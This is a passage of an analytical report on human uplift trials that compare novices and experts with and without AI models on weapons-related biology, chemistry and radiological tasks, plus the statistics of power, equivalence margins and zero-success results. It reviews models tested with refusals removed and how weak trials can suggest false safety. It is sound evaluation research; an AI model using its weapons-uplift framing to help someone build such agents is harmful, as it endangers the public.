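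Newer models still struggle with cloning. According to *LABBench2* (2026), models have passed human level on an older set of cloning questions, although there are doubts about how well the human comparison was done. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) sets a harder test, in which the model must design an entire experiment. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall, and even with ten attempts at each task it left 14 of 50 protocol-writing tasks unsolved. It tended to fail by omitting a check that an experienced biologist would make routinely, and rarely because it lacked basic knowledge. A novice would not notice the omission. The trial's cloning task was simpler than these, so a model could well solve it and still fail the harder ones.

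Good advice could have produced substantial uplift on the cloning task. If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate of those who chose the right pieces, about 25 of the 77 people with models would have completed the task, or 32%, compared with 18% of people with the internet alone. That estimate is generous, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better with their hands, and someone who began with a workable plan, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong one would count as a planning failure. Good advice would have done less for the main outcome, because only 14 people with models succeeded at producing virus, which the core sequence required.

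Fourteen of the 76 people in the internet group completed the cloning task without a model's advice, slightly more than in the group with models. The 29 workable plans all belong to people with models, so that count cannot show by itself whether the models misled people or failed to correct mistakes they would have made anyway. If the models misled people, removing the bad advice would only bring the group back to the baseline. A trial that gave novices the newer models would be a much better guide than any recount.

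### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

The reanalysis is relevant to an older dispute about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. Those who consider it a barrier to weapons think a novice with perfect instructions would still fail. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, states that skill, rather than knowledge, is often the main obstacle for someone untrained in biology.

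The trial still gives this view considerable support. Even after the recount, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed to complete the cloning task. More than four in five people with models failed to produce enough virus, although the virus was a harmless one that Active Site considers simpler to make than influenza. These were students who worked five days a week in a fully equipped laboratory, with help from models that had their filters off. Somebody working in secret would first have to find the equipment and materials, and would have no blinded scientist to test the product. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models also came to find them less helpful, while people without them increasingly believed that a model would have helped.

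In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) agree that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure can take years to learn and that such expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but they object to treating it as the same thing as basic laboratory skill. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days under supervision or weeks alone, and can learn to follow a protocol in order or recognize common failures in weeks to months. They point to the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022, and to the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering living systems. They also argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills.

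The numbers of graduates and competitors are weak evidence about someone working alone, since most of these people had teachers. The trial is better evidence, and on cell culture it supports SecureBio's view. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group taught themselves in eight weeks. The models also seemed to help most clearly with cell culture, and they helped least with cloning, which began with a problem on a computer. If manual skill had been the main obstacle to uplift from the models, one would expect roughly the reverse.

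Which skills a dangerous outcome requires is still disputed. If Jia and colleagues are right that foundational skills are enough, a persistent novice could acquire them in weeks or months. If a real project nearly always raises problems that no manual covers, a novice would need years to learn to handle them, unless a model can supply the judgment as well. The trial cannot settle this because it stopped after eight weeks and no participant had to carry one piece of work from beginning to end. It also did not test people who already have the skills, for whom tacit knowledge is no barrier.

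### How far did the result move people?

A good null result should change readers' minds, and this one differed from what forecasters had predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they knew the trial's outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with median guesses of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, though the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

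Respondents also estimated the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Although the trial was careful, cost $1.9 million and surprised most of the people asked, fewer than half of them lowered their estimate of the risk. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which cuts the odds by about a third. A null result from a test with 36% power, as in the worked example above, cuts them by about the same proportion. The match is partly coincidence, because both medians are rounded and the risk of an outbreak depends on much besides AI, but a shift of roughly that size is reasonable after a trial with so little power.

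Some of the shift in the estimates may have had nothing to do with the models, because the internet group also did worse than expected, which is a reason to worry less about novices in general. Righetti counts this result among the trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided, and future trials now have a baseline. The estimates also drew closer together in the second survey, but respondents had by then seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so the agreement can't all be attributed to the trial.

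A positive result would apparently have been more persuasive. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat with newer models in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median estimate of the outbreak risk more than doubled, to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

These respondents had no particular reason to think that Active Site wanted a null result. An official reading a rival government's report would have reason to suspect that the government wanted one, and should presumably change their view less. The forecasters also gave their second answers before SecureBio and RAND had published the recount. They expected only 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. Anyone who now attributes more of the null result to the models' advice has a reason to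 expect a higher figure.

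## What have the other human trials found?

Besides Active Site, about ten research teams and developers have published trials comparing people with and without an AI model on tasks related to weapons or on harmless substitutes. The trials from 2024 found no significant uplift, but several later ones found considerable uplift. Most trials took place at desks and had few participants.

### The first null results

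In January 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They had small teams plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and experts judged how viable the plans were. According to Gupta and colleagues, who summarize earlier trials alongside the one they ran for Amazon, the RAND trial had 15 teams, used models from the summer of 2023 and produced a p-value of 0.64. This means that if the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap in viability at least this large 64% of the time. But with 15 teams of several different types, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

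OpenAI published a larger study in the same month. Fifty biology experts and 50 students did written tasks about creating a biological threat. They could all use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Graders marked the answers out of ten. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI concluded that the model gave at most a mild uplift, because neither gain was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

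Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, objected that OpenAI's strict Bonferroni correction had turned positive signs into a null result. OpenAI had compared the groups on several measures at several stages of the task, which raises the chance of a false alarm. The correction offsets this by dividing the usual 5% cutoff by the number of comparisons, so ten comparisons would each have a cutoff of 0.5%. The stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but also misses more real effects. A comparison that had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% cutoff has only about a 50% chance at 0.5%.

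Marcus had a good point. The correction protects patients from useless drugs in a drug trial, but in a safety test it protects the developer from false alarms and makes a danger easier to overlook. It also ignores the direction of the results, although a consistent set of gains is some evidence of an effect even if no single gain is significant. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same people produced all the scores and accurate answers also tend to be complete. Dropping the correction would not have been a good solution, since OpenAI could then more easily have found a significant result by chance. Choosing one main outcome in advance avoids the problem, although Active Site's experience shows that researchers can choose badly.

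Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3 compared three groups drawn from 30 experts and again found no significant uplift, according to Gupta and colleagues.

### Novices at a desk

The strongest positive result comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities. The team gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, novices with models got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet, so they were right about three and a half times as often. The paper's headline says they were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

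The models were ordinary versions with their safeguards on, but about 90% of the people using them gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards. Novices with models also outscored experts without them on three of the four question sets that allowed the comparison, though the experts had at most half an hour per question.

Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49% and the novices 25%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants used the models poorly, and found that those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Some of the measured uplift therefore came from participants passing on a model's answer. That would be enough for an attacker who needed only a correct document, but it is little evidence of whether they could carry out the work. After the Active Site trial, Hong and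 colleagues likewise warn that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate a model's effect in a physical laboratory.

Models gave no benefit on one of the eight sets, a long virology task on which people scored 53% with them and 58% without. Both groups had received the published paper that contained the key method. Zhang and colleagues think the models had less to contribute because participants only had to read the paper, not find it. This explanation is not certain, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If this explanation is right, much of the uplift on desk-based tasks comes from finding and digesting published work, and would shrink for anyone who already had the right paper.

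Amazon's study was far larger, with 527 participants writing attack plans, but its results look more like those from 2024. Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift for biological or nuclear plans. The model improved the non-scientific parts of existing chemical plans, but only the gain for radiological plans met the full standard.

To meet the study's strict standard, the gain on at least one measure of quality had to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction and equal at least a tenth of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. A model that helped a great deal with new plans but not with existing ones would have failed to qualify. This could realistically happen, because in at least one of the four domains the two kinds of help moved significantly in opposite directions. Marcus's objection therefore applies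 to this study too. The size requirement alone could also change a verdict. In OpenAI's study, the experts' gain of 0.88 points out of ten would have narrowly missed it even if the gain had been significant.

After the radiological result, Amazon added training and filters and repeated the test. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds, but this finding applies only to the model with its new protections.

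### Two small laboratory trials

Only two other trials in this record took place in a laboratory. Anthropic reported no evidence of uplift from its 2025 trial, which had eight participants, according to Gupta and colleagues. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the other, a Los Alamos pilot, in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five of them could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet.

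Three of the five people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about half the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with the model had succeeded. The paper reports that three of the five without it had, but the successes it describes add up to two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which would tend to narrow the gap.

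Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy. They recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because a comparison group that succeeds without it leaves no room for improvement. Active Site's core sequence was that hard, but most people couldn't complete it with AI either. A useful task must be hard without the model but feasible with it, and researchers can't easily choose one before they know how much the model helps. Romero-Severson's team at Los Alamos would collect detailed observations of where people fail instead of seeking statistical significance. Those observations would help developers improve safeguards, but a government would struggle to use them as proof of compliance because a rival could interpret them differently.

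Their notes contain one good example of how a model can fail in a laboratory. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could handle video and audio, frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The problem seemed to disappear with o1.

### Anthropic's trials and their missing comparison groups

Anthropic has published more of these trials than any other developer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so it evidently omits OpenAI's 2024 study. Reflection AI has since run a small trial, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes from the results that neither the company's model nor a rival Chinese model gives novices material uplift.

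In the trial that the institute describes, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, which Anthropic chose as the most accessible alternative to a model, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues report that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, but they report no significance test. Zhang and colleagues note that such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections.

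To test Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defense. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors and did significantly better than the six who had only the internet, but no one wrote a complete protocol.

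Earlier models went through similar trials. People using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for people using the older Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours instead of three, and they may have been better biologists. With groups of about ten, a difference of one error is weak evidence of which model is more helpful. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 is only slightly larger.

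Later trials were reported with smaller comparison groups or none. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported "significant uplift" without giving scores. In its biological trial of the same model, Anthropic used five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user, and reported no comparison group.

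Another exercise for Mythos 5 asked teams to protect crops from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outperformed all three teams with a specialist, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. But generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five by chance. No team worked without the model, so there was no direct evidence that specialists would otherwise have won. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams for Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better.

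Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 includes no comparison with an internet-only group. The company explains in the report that it may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. Omitting them is reasonable for a developer that already assumes its model is dangerous and protects it accordingly, but it is less helpful to anyone using the public record to judge another model, since these comparisons are becoming rarer as models improve.

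Anthropic now relies partly on estimates of what people could have done without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from November in which 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another said their task would be impossible to finish within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 days without it. These figures suggest that the model saves a lot of time, which a trial that counts only successes would not measure. But participants can misjudge how much a model helps, as those who worked without one in Active Site's trial may have done.

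### What separates the null results from the positive ones?

The table lists the trials that reported a result relative to a comparison group. "Refusals removed" means participants used a version of the model without its usual training to decline dangerous requests.

| Trial | Year | Participants | Task | Baseline | Result | Refusals removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2024 | 15 teams | Attack plan, biological | Internet | No significant difference | No |
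| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written tasks on biological threats | Internet | Small gains, not significant after correction | For some |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 | 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed CBRN tasks | No model | No significant uplift | For one group |
| Anthropic, laboratory | 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No model | No evidence of uplift | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 8–10 per group | Acquisition plan, biological | Internet | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times as high, no significance test | Yes |
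| Los Alamos | 2025 | 10 novices | Harmless laboratory task | Internet | 3 of 5 succeeded at first, against 1 of 5 | Not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | 57 novices | Biology questions and coding | Internet | Accuracy over 17%, against about 5% | No |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 2026 | 18 biologists | Virus protocol on paper | Internet | Significantly better, none complete | Yes |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | 2026 | 10 chemists | Chemical weapon plan | Internet | "Significant uplift", no scores | Yes |
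| Gupta and colleagues | 2026 | 527 people with little training | Attack plans in four domains | Internet | Material uplift for radiological plans only | Not stated |

The setting explains part of the difference. Neither laboratory trial in the table found a significant benefit, nor did Active Site on its main outcome. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. However, two of the three laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer, and Active Site's pooled estimate leaned toward a benefit. These results are compatible with a smaller effect in the laboratory, but also with a moderate one that the trials were too small to detect.

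Desk trials do not always find a gain, and their results vary with the age of the model. All three from 2024 were null, while four of the five since then found a clear gain and the fifth, Amazon's, found one in a single domain. This fits what one would expect from better models, but it could still be chance. If Amazon's trial counts as a null, randomly shuffling the eight results would make all three 2024 trials null about 7% of the time. That figure does not account for having tried several other explanations first.

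The trials' verdicts are not comparable because they rest on different standards. Anthropic reported a ratio for Opus 4 without a significance test, while Amazon required statistical significance, a minimum effect size and success at two different tasks. The Opus 4 trial had fewer than a dozen people in each group, so it would have had difficulty meeting Amazon's standard even if the uplift was real. Amazon's null results might look like modest gains if presented as ratios. Three of the four positive desk trials also come from Anthropic, which makes it hard to separate the effect of newer models from the effects of Anthropic's methods and choice of tasks.

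Whether a trial removed refusals doesn't explain the pattern well. Zhang and colleagues left them in place and found a large gain, while one group in the Claude 3 trial used a version without refusals and the trial's result was still null. Refusals could still have hidden uplift in particular trials, such as RAND's, where teams used models with their safeguards on and had trouble with refusals.

The effect of expertise is harder to assess because few trials compare experts with novices directly. In OpenAI's study, experts' accuracy rose more than three times as much as students', but neither gain was statistically significant after correction. Zhang and colleagues tested only novices, and when Anthropic compared Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 with the internet alone, all the participants had doctorates. Experts and novices both benefited, but on different tasks and with different models, so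 these trials cannot show which group benefits more.

In a group of six or ten people, only a large difference reaches significance, so small trials that report a significant effect tend to overstate it. Readers who discount small null results for lack of power should also discount the size of small positive ones. The estimate from Zhang and colleagues is more precise than the others, but it measures answers to hard questions, and answering those is several steps removed from making a weapon.

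### Should anyone take the null results at face value?

In December 2024 Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made the best-known case for doing so in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed research on two possible dangers: language models that help people find information and plan, and specialized AI tools that help design biological material. They concluded that the available evidence did not show an immediate risk from the models of the time. A model that repeats what is already on the internet adds little, and someone with good information would still need materials, equipment and skill. On this view, the burden of proof was on the people predicting danger, and researchers had looked for evidence of it without finding any.

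Much of this argument still stands. No published trial has shown novices completing dangerous work that they could not have done without a model, and no trial could ethically test this. In written work, even doctoral biologists with Mythos Preview made several errors that would each have ruined the procedure. In the results that Mowshowitz quotes for Mythos 5.2, no report had ever scored more than three out of ten for feasibility. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models still got more than four-fifths of the questions wrong.

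These facts show that people with models still fail, but not that the models don't help. Someone who makes four fatal errors instead of eight has gained something, even though both plans would fail, and that gain could matter a great deal if a colleague can correct the other four. A trial in which nobody succeeded is good evidence that uplift stayed below the level needed for success, but poor evidence that there was no uplift.

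Peppin and colleagues described the research as immature and often limited in its methods and transparency, and called for better studies of how future models might increase the risk. Anyone who cites their review as proof of safety is relying on the early trials more heavily than they did. Many of those trials could have detected only a large effect, and they used models that are now two or three years old.

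Later results have weakened Peppin and colleagues' case most for desk work. Zhang and colleagues found a gain too large to dismiss as chance among people using 2025 models with safeguards on. Amazon's radiological result met a deliberately strict standard. The laboratory results give Peppin and colleagues more support, since Active Site ran a much larger and more careful trial than any they could review and still found no significant benefit on its main outcome. But the later recount of its cloning task traced many failures to bad advice, which newer models are less likely to give.

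Anthropic, the developer with the most trials, no longer offers a finding of no uplift for people with basic technical training. It considers it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 could significantly help them make known biological or chemical weapons, and treats the model as if it could. Anthropic does conclude that Mythos 5 falls short of a much higher threshold, being able to replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. It calls this judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

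## How many participants would a persuasive null result need?

A trial would need about 1,000 people, half with the model and half without, to show that a harmless model does not double novices' success rate on a laboratory task as hard as Active Site's. Active Site's trial had 153. Only three of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants. The number required depends mostly on how often people succeed without the model and how much uplift the trial has to rule out.

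### What "not significant" leaves open

The p-value on Active Site's main outcome was 0.76, which shows only that the data would be unsurprising if the models gave no help. It does not mean there is a 76% chance that they gave no help. As *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains, the calculation assumes that there is no effect, so it can't measure how probable that assumption is. The same data might also be unsurprising if the effect were large. If we instead assume that models double the success rate, Active Site's data give a p-value of roughly 0.08, so by the usual 5% standard the trial rejected neither assumption.

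The confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, so it includes both no effect (1) and a doubling (2). An official who reads only "p = 0.76" may conclude that the question is settled, but the interval shows that it isn't. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which 39% of Australian students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw significance tests, compared with 13% when they saw confidence intervals. But across 55 studies, Lytsy and colleagues found that researchers and even statisticians often misread both significance tests and confidence intervals.

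Even a trial with high statistical power needs to report its confidence interval. Suppose a trial has 350 people in each group, which gives it 90% power to detect a doubling from a 6.6% baseline. In the internet group 23 people succeed, and in the model group 34 do. The p-value is about 0.06, so it would be true to report that a well-powered trial found no significant uplift. But the success rate was 1.48 times as high with the model, with an interval from 0.89 to 2.46, and the data fit a doubling slightly better than they fit no effect.

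### The price of a hard task

The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

*n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²*

Here *p₀* is the success rate without the model and *p₁* is the rate with it. The 1.645 comes from a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate, and the 1.282 comes from 90% power. The formula assumes that the groups are equal in size, participants succeed or fail independently, and the counts approximately follow a bell curve.

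Active Site planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The formula gives 72 people per group for those rates, close to the 75 that Hong and colleagues calculated. But the internet group's success rate was only 6.6%. To detect a doubling from there to 13.2%, the formula gives 347 people per group, and the stricter exact test that Active Site used would require about 375.

A low baseline success rate means a study needs more participants, because nearly everyone fails in both groups and most results provide little information about the difference between them. Active Site planned for a success rate slightly more than twice as high with models. Detecting the same relative increase from a baseline of 6.6% would take nearly four times as many participants as planned. The study had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which corresponds to a 12.4% success rate with models, and 73% power to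 detect an odds ratio of 3, which corresponds to 17.5%.

The planning error came from two of the three core tasks. The team had assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. It had assumed 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production, but the actual rates were 18% and 12%. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies. This would help, but a pilot large enough to measure a 6.6% success rate accurately is itself a substantial trial.

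### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary trial starts from the assumption that there is no effect, and researchers reject that assumption only if the data give strong enough evidence against it. A government that wants to report "no uplift" can therefore probably do so by running a small trial.

Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is too large to accept. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), researchers fix an equivalence margin in advance and may claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies inside it. A full equivalence test has a limit on each side. A ban on weapons assistance would need only the upper limit, since nobody would object to a model that hindered weapon makers. Statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test.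 Drug companies already use it to show that a medicine doesn't raise the risk of a side effect by more than an acceptable amount, which is close to what a government would have to show about uplift.

When the margin is a ratio of success rates, the number needed in each group is approximately:

*n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [(1 − p₀)/p₀ + (1 − p₁)/p₁] ÷ [ln(margin ÷ true ratio)]²*

The table applies this to a 6.6% baseline, again with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model exactly at the margin and a 90% chance of clearing one with the true effect shown.

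| True effect of the model on the success rate | People per group to show it is below 2 | People per group to show it is below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ratio of 1) | 505 | 1,475 |
| 20% increase | 850 | 4,430 |
| 42% increase, Active Site's pooled estimate | 1,740 | 68,000 |

The numbers rise steeply when the true effect is close to the margin, because a trial has to distinguish the two. EMA's stricter convention allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly clearing a model and would add about 23% to every figure. An easier task would need far fewer participants. At cell culture's 55% baseline, a trial with about 85 people per group could rule out a 50% increase if the model had no effect.

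In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues set a minimum effect size but did not require evidence that the model's effect was below it. They also required statistical significance to find uplift, so a result too imprecise to be significant counted in the model's favor. Under an equivalence test, the same result would have counted against the model, or at least have been inconclusive.

Active Site spent roughly $12,400 per participant. At that rate, if the model has no effect, a trial would cost about $12.5 million to rule out a doubling and about $37 million to rule out a 50% increase. Any government with a frontier AI industry could pay this, but time is a harder constraint. If one laboratory took 153 people at a time for eight weeks each, the smaller trial would last about a year and the larger one about three, by which time the models would be obsolete. Several laboratories could work in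 parallel, but they would all have to run the tasks in the same way.

Reversing the burden stops a government from benefiting from a small trial, but the government can still benefit from a careless one. EMA warns that a trial with poor sensitivity makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false finding of equivalence more likely. If a third of the people in the model group hardly used the model, a true doubling would look like an increase of only two-thirds, and recruiting more people of the same kind would not correct the error. This is a realistic worry, because use in Active Site's model group ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) over the eight weeks. Four people in the internet group also admitted to occasionally using AI tools, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

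A medical trial that compares a new drug with an established one can add a third group, given a placebo, to check whether the trial can detect the effect of a drug known to work. An uplift trial could run a similar check by giving some novices an expert tutor. If the tutored group did no better than the internet group, the trial could not have detected much uplift from a model either.

### When nobody succeeds

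A trial in which no participant completes the task does not prove that the model is safe, though a report can make it sound that way. Under the rule of three, if nobody succeeds in *n* attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 30 attempts with no successes, the rate could be nearly 10%.

The rule comes from the chance that all *n* attempts fail, which is (1 − *π*)<sup>*n*</sup> if each attempt has a chance *π* of success. The upper limit is the value of *π* that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is 9.5% for 30 attempts. The rule uses three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

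None of the 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview wrote a complete virus protocol. By the exact formula, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 22% among similar people given the same 16 hours. Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 biologists, all failing, to bring that limit down to 0.1%.

Even that limit would hold only for people like the participants, and only if the graders would have recognized a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of drug trials that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

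A risk ratio also can't measure uplift on a task that nobody can do unaided, because the ratio becomes zero or infinite when one group has no successes (*Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*). A treaty that used very hard tasks, as the Los Alamos team recommended for trials, would therefore need to limit the success rate itself, such as "no more than 1% of novices succeed with the model", because any multiple of a zero unaided rate is still zero.

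### Why rare successes matter more than averages

Suppose 1,000 people around the world independently try to make a weapon, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding alone. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. If a model doubles each person's chance to two in 10,000, the chance of at least one success rises to 18%. Each person's chance has risen by one hundredth of a percentage point, and a trial would need about 257,000 people per group to detect that increase with 90% power. No feasible trial could therefore detect a change that nearly doubles the chance of a catastrophe.

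Researchers therefore use easier tasks, where success is common enough to measure, and assume that a model that doesn't help much with those won't help much with an actual weapon. This assumption is reasonable if the model helps people of all abilities about equally, but not if it does little for most people and a great deal for the few who were already close to succeeding.

A comparison of averages can miss a large gain for a few people. Suppose experts mark plans from zero to ten, and a model lifts one person in 50 from a two to a ten while doing nothing for the other 49. The average rises by only 0.16 points, far below the one point that Amazon required. In Amazon's biology study, Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift on average, but experts rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level or better. There is no matching figure for plans written without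 the model, so nobody can tell whether the best plans improved. Publishing the share of plans above a high mark in both groups would help, and the scores already exist. However, measuring that share precisely would take many more participants, because excellent plans are rare.

### Getting more from fewer people

The easiest improvement is to record how far people get, since a participant who completes nine steps out of ten has shown more than one who gives up at the first. With a graded score, a trial can detect a difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) with about 69 people per group. When Hong and colleagues scored progress this way, they estimated that the probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96% for each task. But progress may not lead to success. In the cloning task, the model group was ahead at every step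 except the last. A graded score also requires agreement on how much danger each step represents, and a ban on helping people make weapons would leave that open to dispute.

A crossover design tests the same people with and without the model, so differences in talent largely cancel out. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover trial needs only a quarter as many people in total as one that compares separate groups. But people can't unlearn what the model taught them, so someone who has learned cell culture with its help is no longer a novice when it is taken away. Amazon avoided this problem by having its crossover group plan without the model on the first day and revise with it on the second. No group revised without the model on the second day, so any improvement might have come from the extra day's work. That flaw would usually exaggerate uplift, which makes Amazon's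 null results for revision somewhat more believable and its positive ones less so.

Statistical models can also pool several tasks, as Hong and colleagues did. For the core sequence, pooling narrowed the interval from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35. Most of the narrowing was at the lower end, which matters least for safety, and the result was still consistent with a doubling. Pooling also assumes that the AI model's effects on different tasks are related. If the AI model helps a great deal with one crucial step but hinders people on the others, the average for a "typical" task will hide the danger.

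Replacing laboratory work with tasks on a computer is cheaper still, and it lets researchers recruit more people and finish before the model is out of date. Gains on such tasks, like those that Zhang and colleagues found, are weak evidence of gains in the laboratory. A null result could be more useful, because models seem to help most with written work. If a precise trial found no benefit even on these tasks, a large benefit in the laboratory would be surprising, unless the model helped in a way the tasks left out, such as by analyzing photographs of a failed experiment.

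### Who would choose the margin?

Statisticians can calculate how many participants a margin would require, but someone else has to decide how much uplift is tolerable. If a ban set its margin at 2, a model could comply while almost doubling the number of novices who succeed. Few ministers would want to defend that in public. A margin of 1.1 would be easier to defend, but proving that a harmless model met it would take about 27,000 participants per group.

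Whether the margin is a ratio or a difference in percentage points can matter as much as its size. Active Site's data can't rule out a doubling of the success rate, but they suggest that models raised it by no more than about seven percentage points. The same trial would fail a test with a twofold margin and pass one with a ten-point margin. Adding ten points to a 6.6% baseline gives 16.6%, about two and a half times the baseline, so the ten-point margin is the looser of the two, even though it sounds stricter to most people.

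Medical researchers have more experience with this problem, but they still rely on judgment. In comments on US draft guidance for non-inferiority trials, EFSPI, a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, called one part of choosing the margin "subjective" and probably often poorly understood.

A regulator can still set the size of increase that a study must rule out. *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety* (Turner, 2020) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration did this for diabetes drugs. In 2007, a disputed analysis linked one such drug to a 43% increase in the odds of a heart attack. The next year, the agency told companies to show before approval that a new drug raised cardiovascular risk by less than 80%. If they could not yet rule out a 30% increase, they would probably have to do so in a large trial after the drug went on sale. Companies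 ran many large trials, none of which found an increased risk, and in 2020 the agency moved to withdraw the rule as outdated. At Active Site's baseline, and with the same 95% intervals, ruling out increases of 80% and 30% would take about 860 and 4,300 people per group, respectively.

The agency could set its limits because it had authority over every company that wanted to sell a drug in the United States, but no equivalent authority exists over states. Governments with leading AI developers would have reason to want a loose margin, since a tight one could keep their most valuable products off the market. Governments without such developers might prefer a tight margin, because they would share the danger and lose less from a strict rule. If each state set its own margin, it could run the trial first and then pick a margin just above the top of the confidence interval. Writing the margin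 into the treaty would prevent this, but negotiators would be tempted to choose whatever their laboratories could afford to test. EMA rejects that practice for drugs and wants researchers to admit when no feasible trial can rule out a difference that matters, instead of adopting an arbitrary margin that they can meet.

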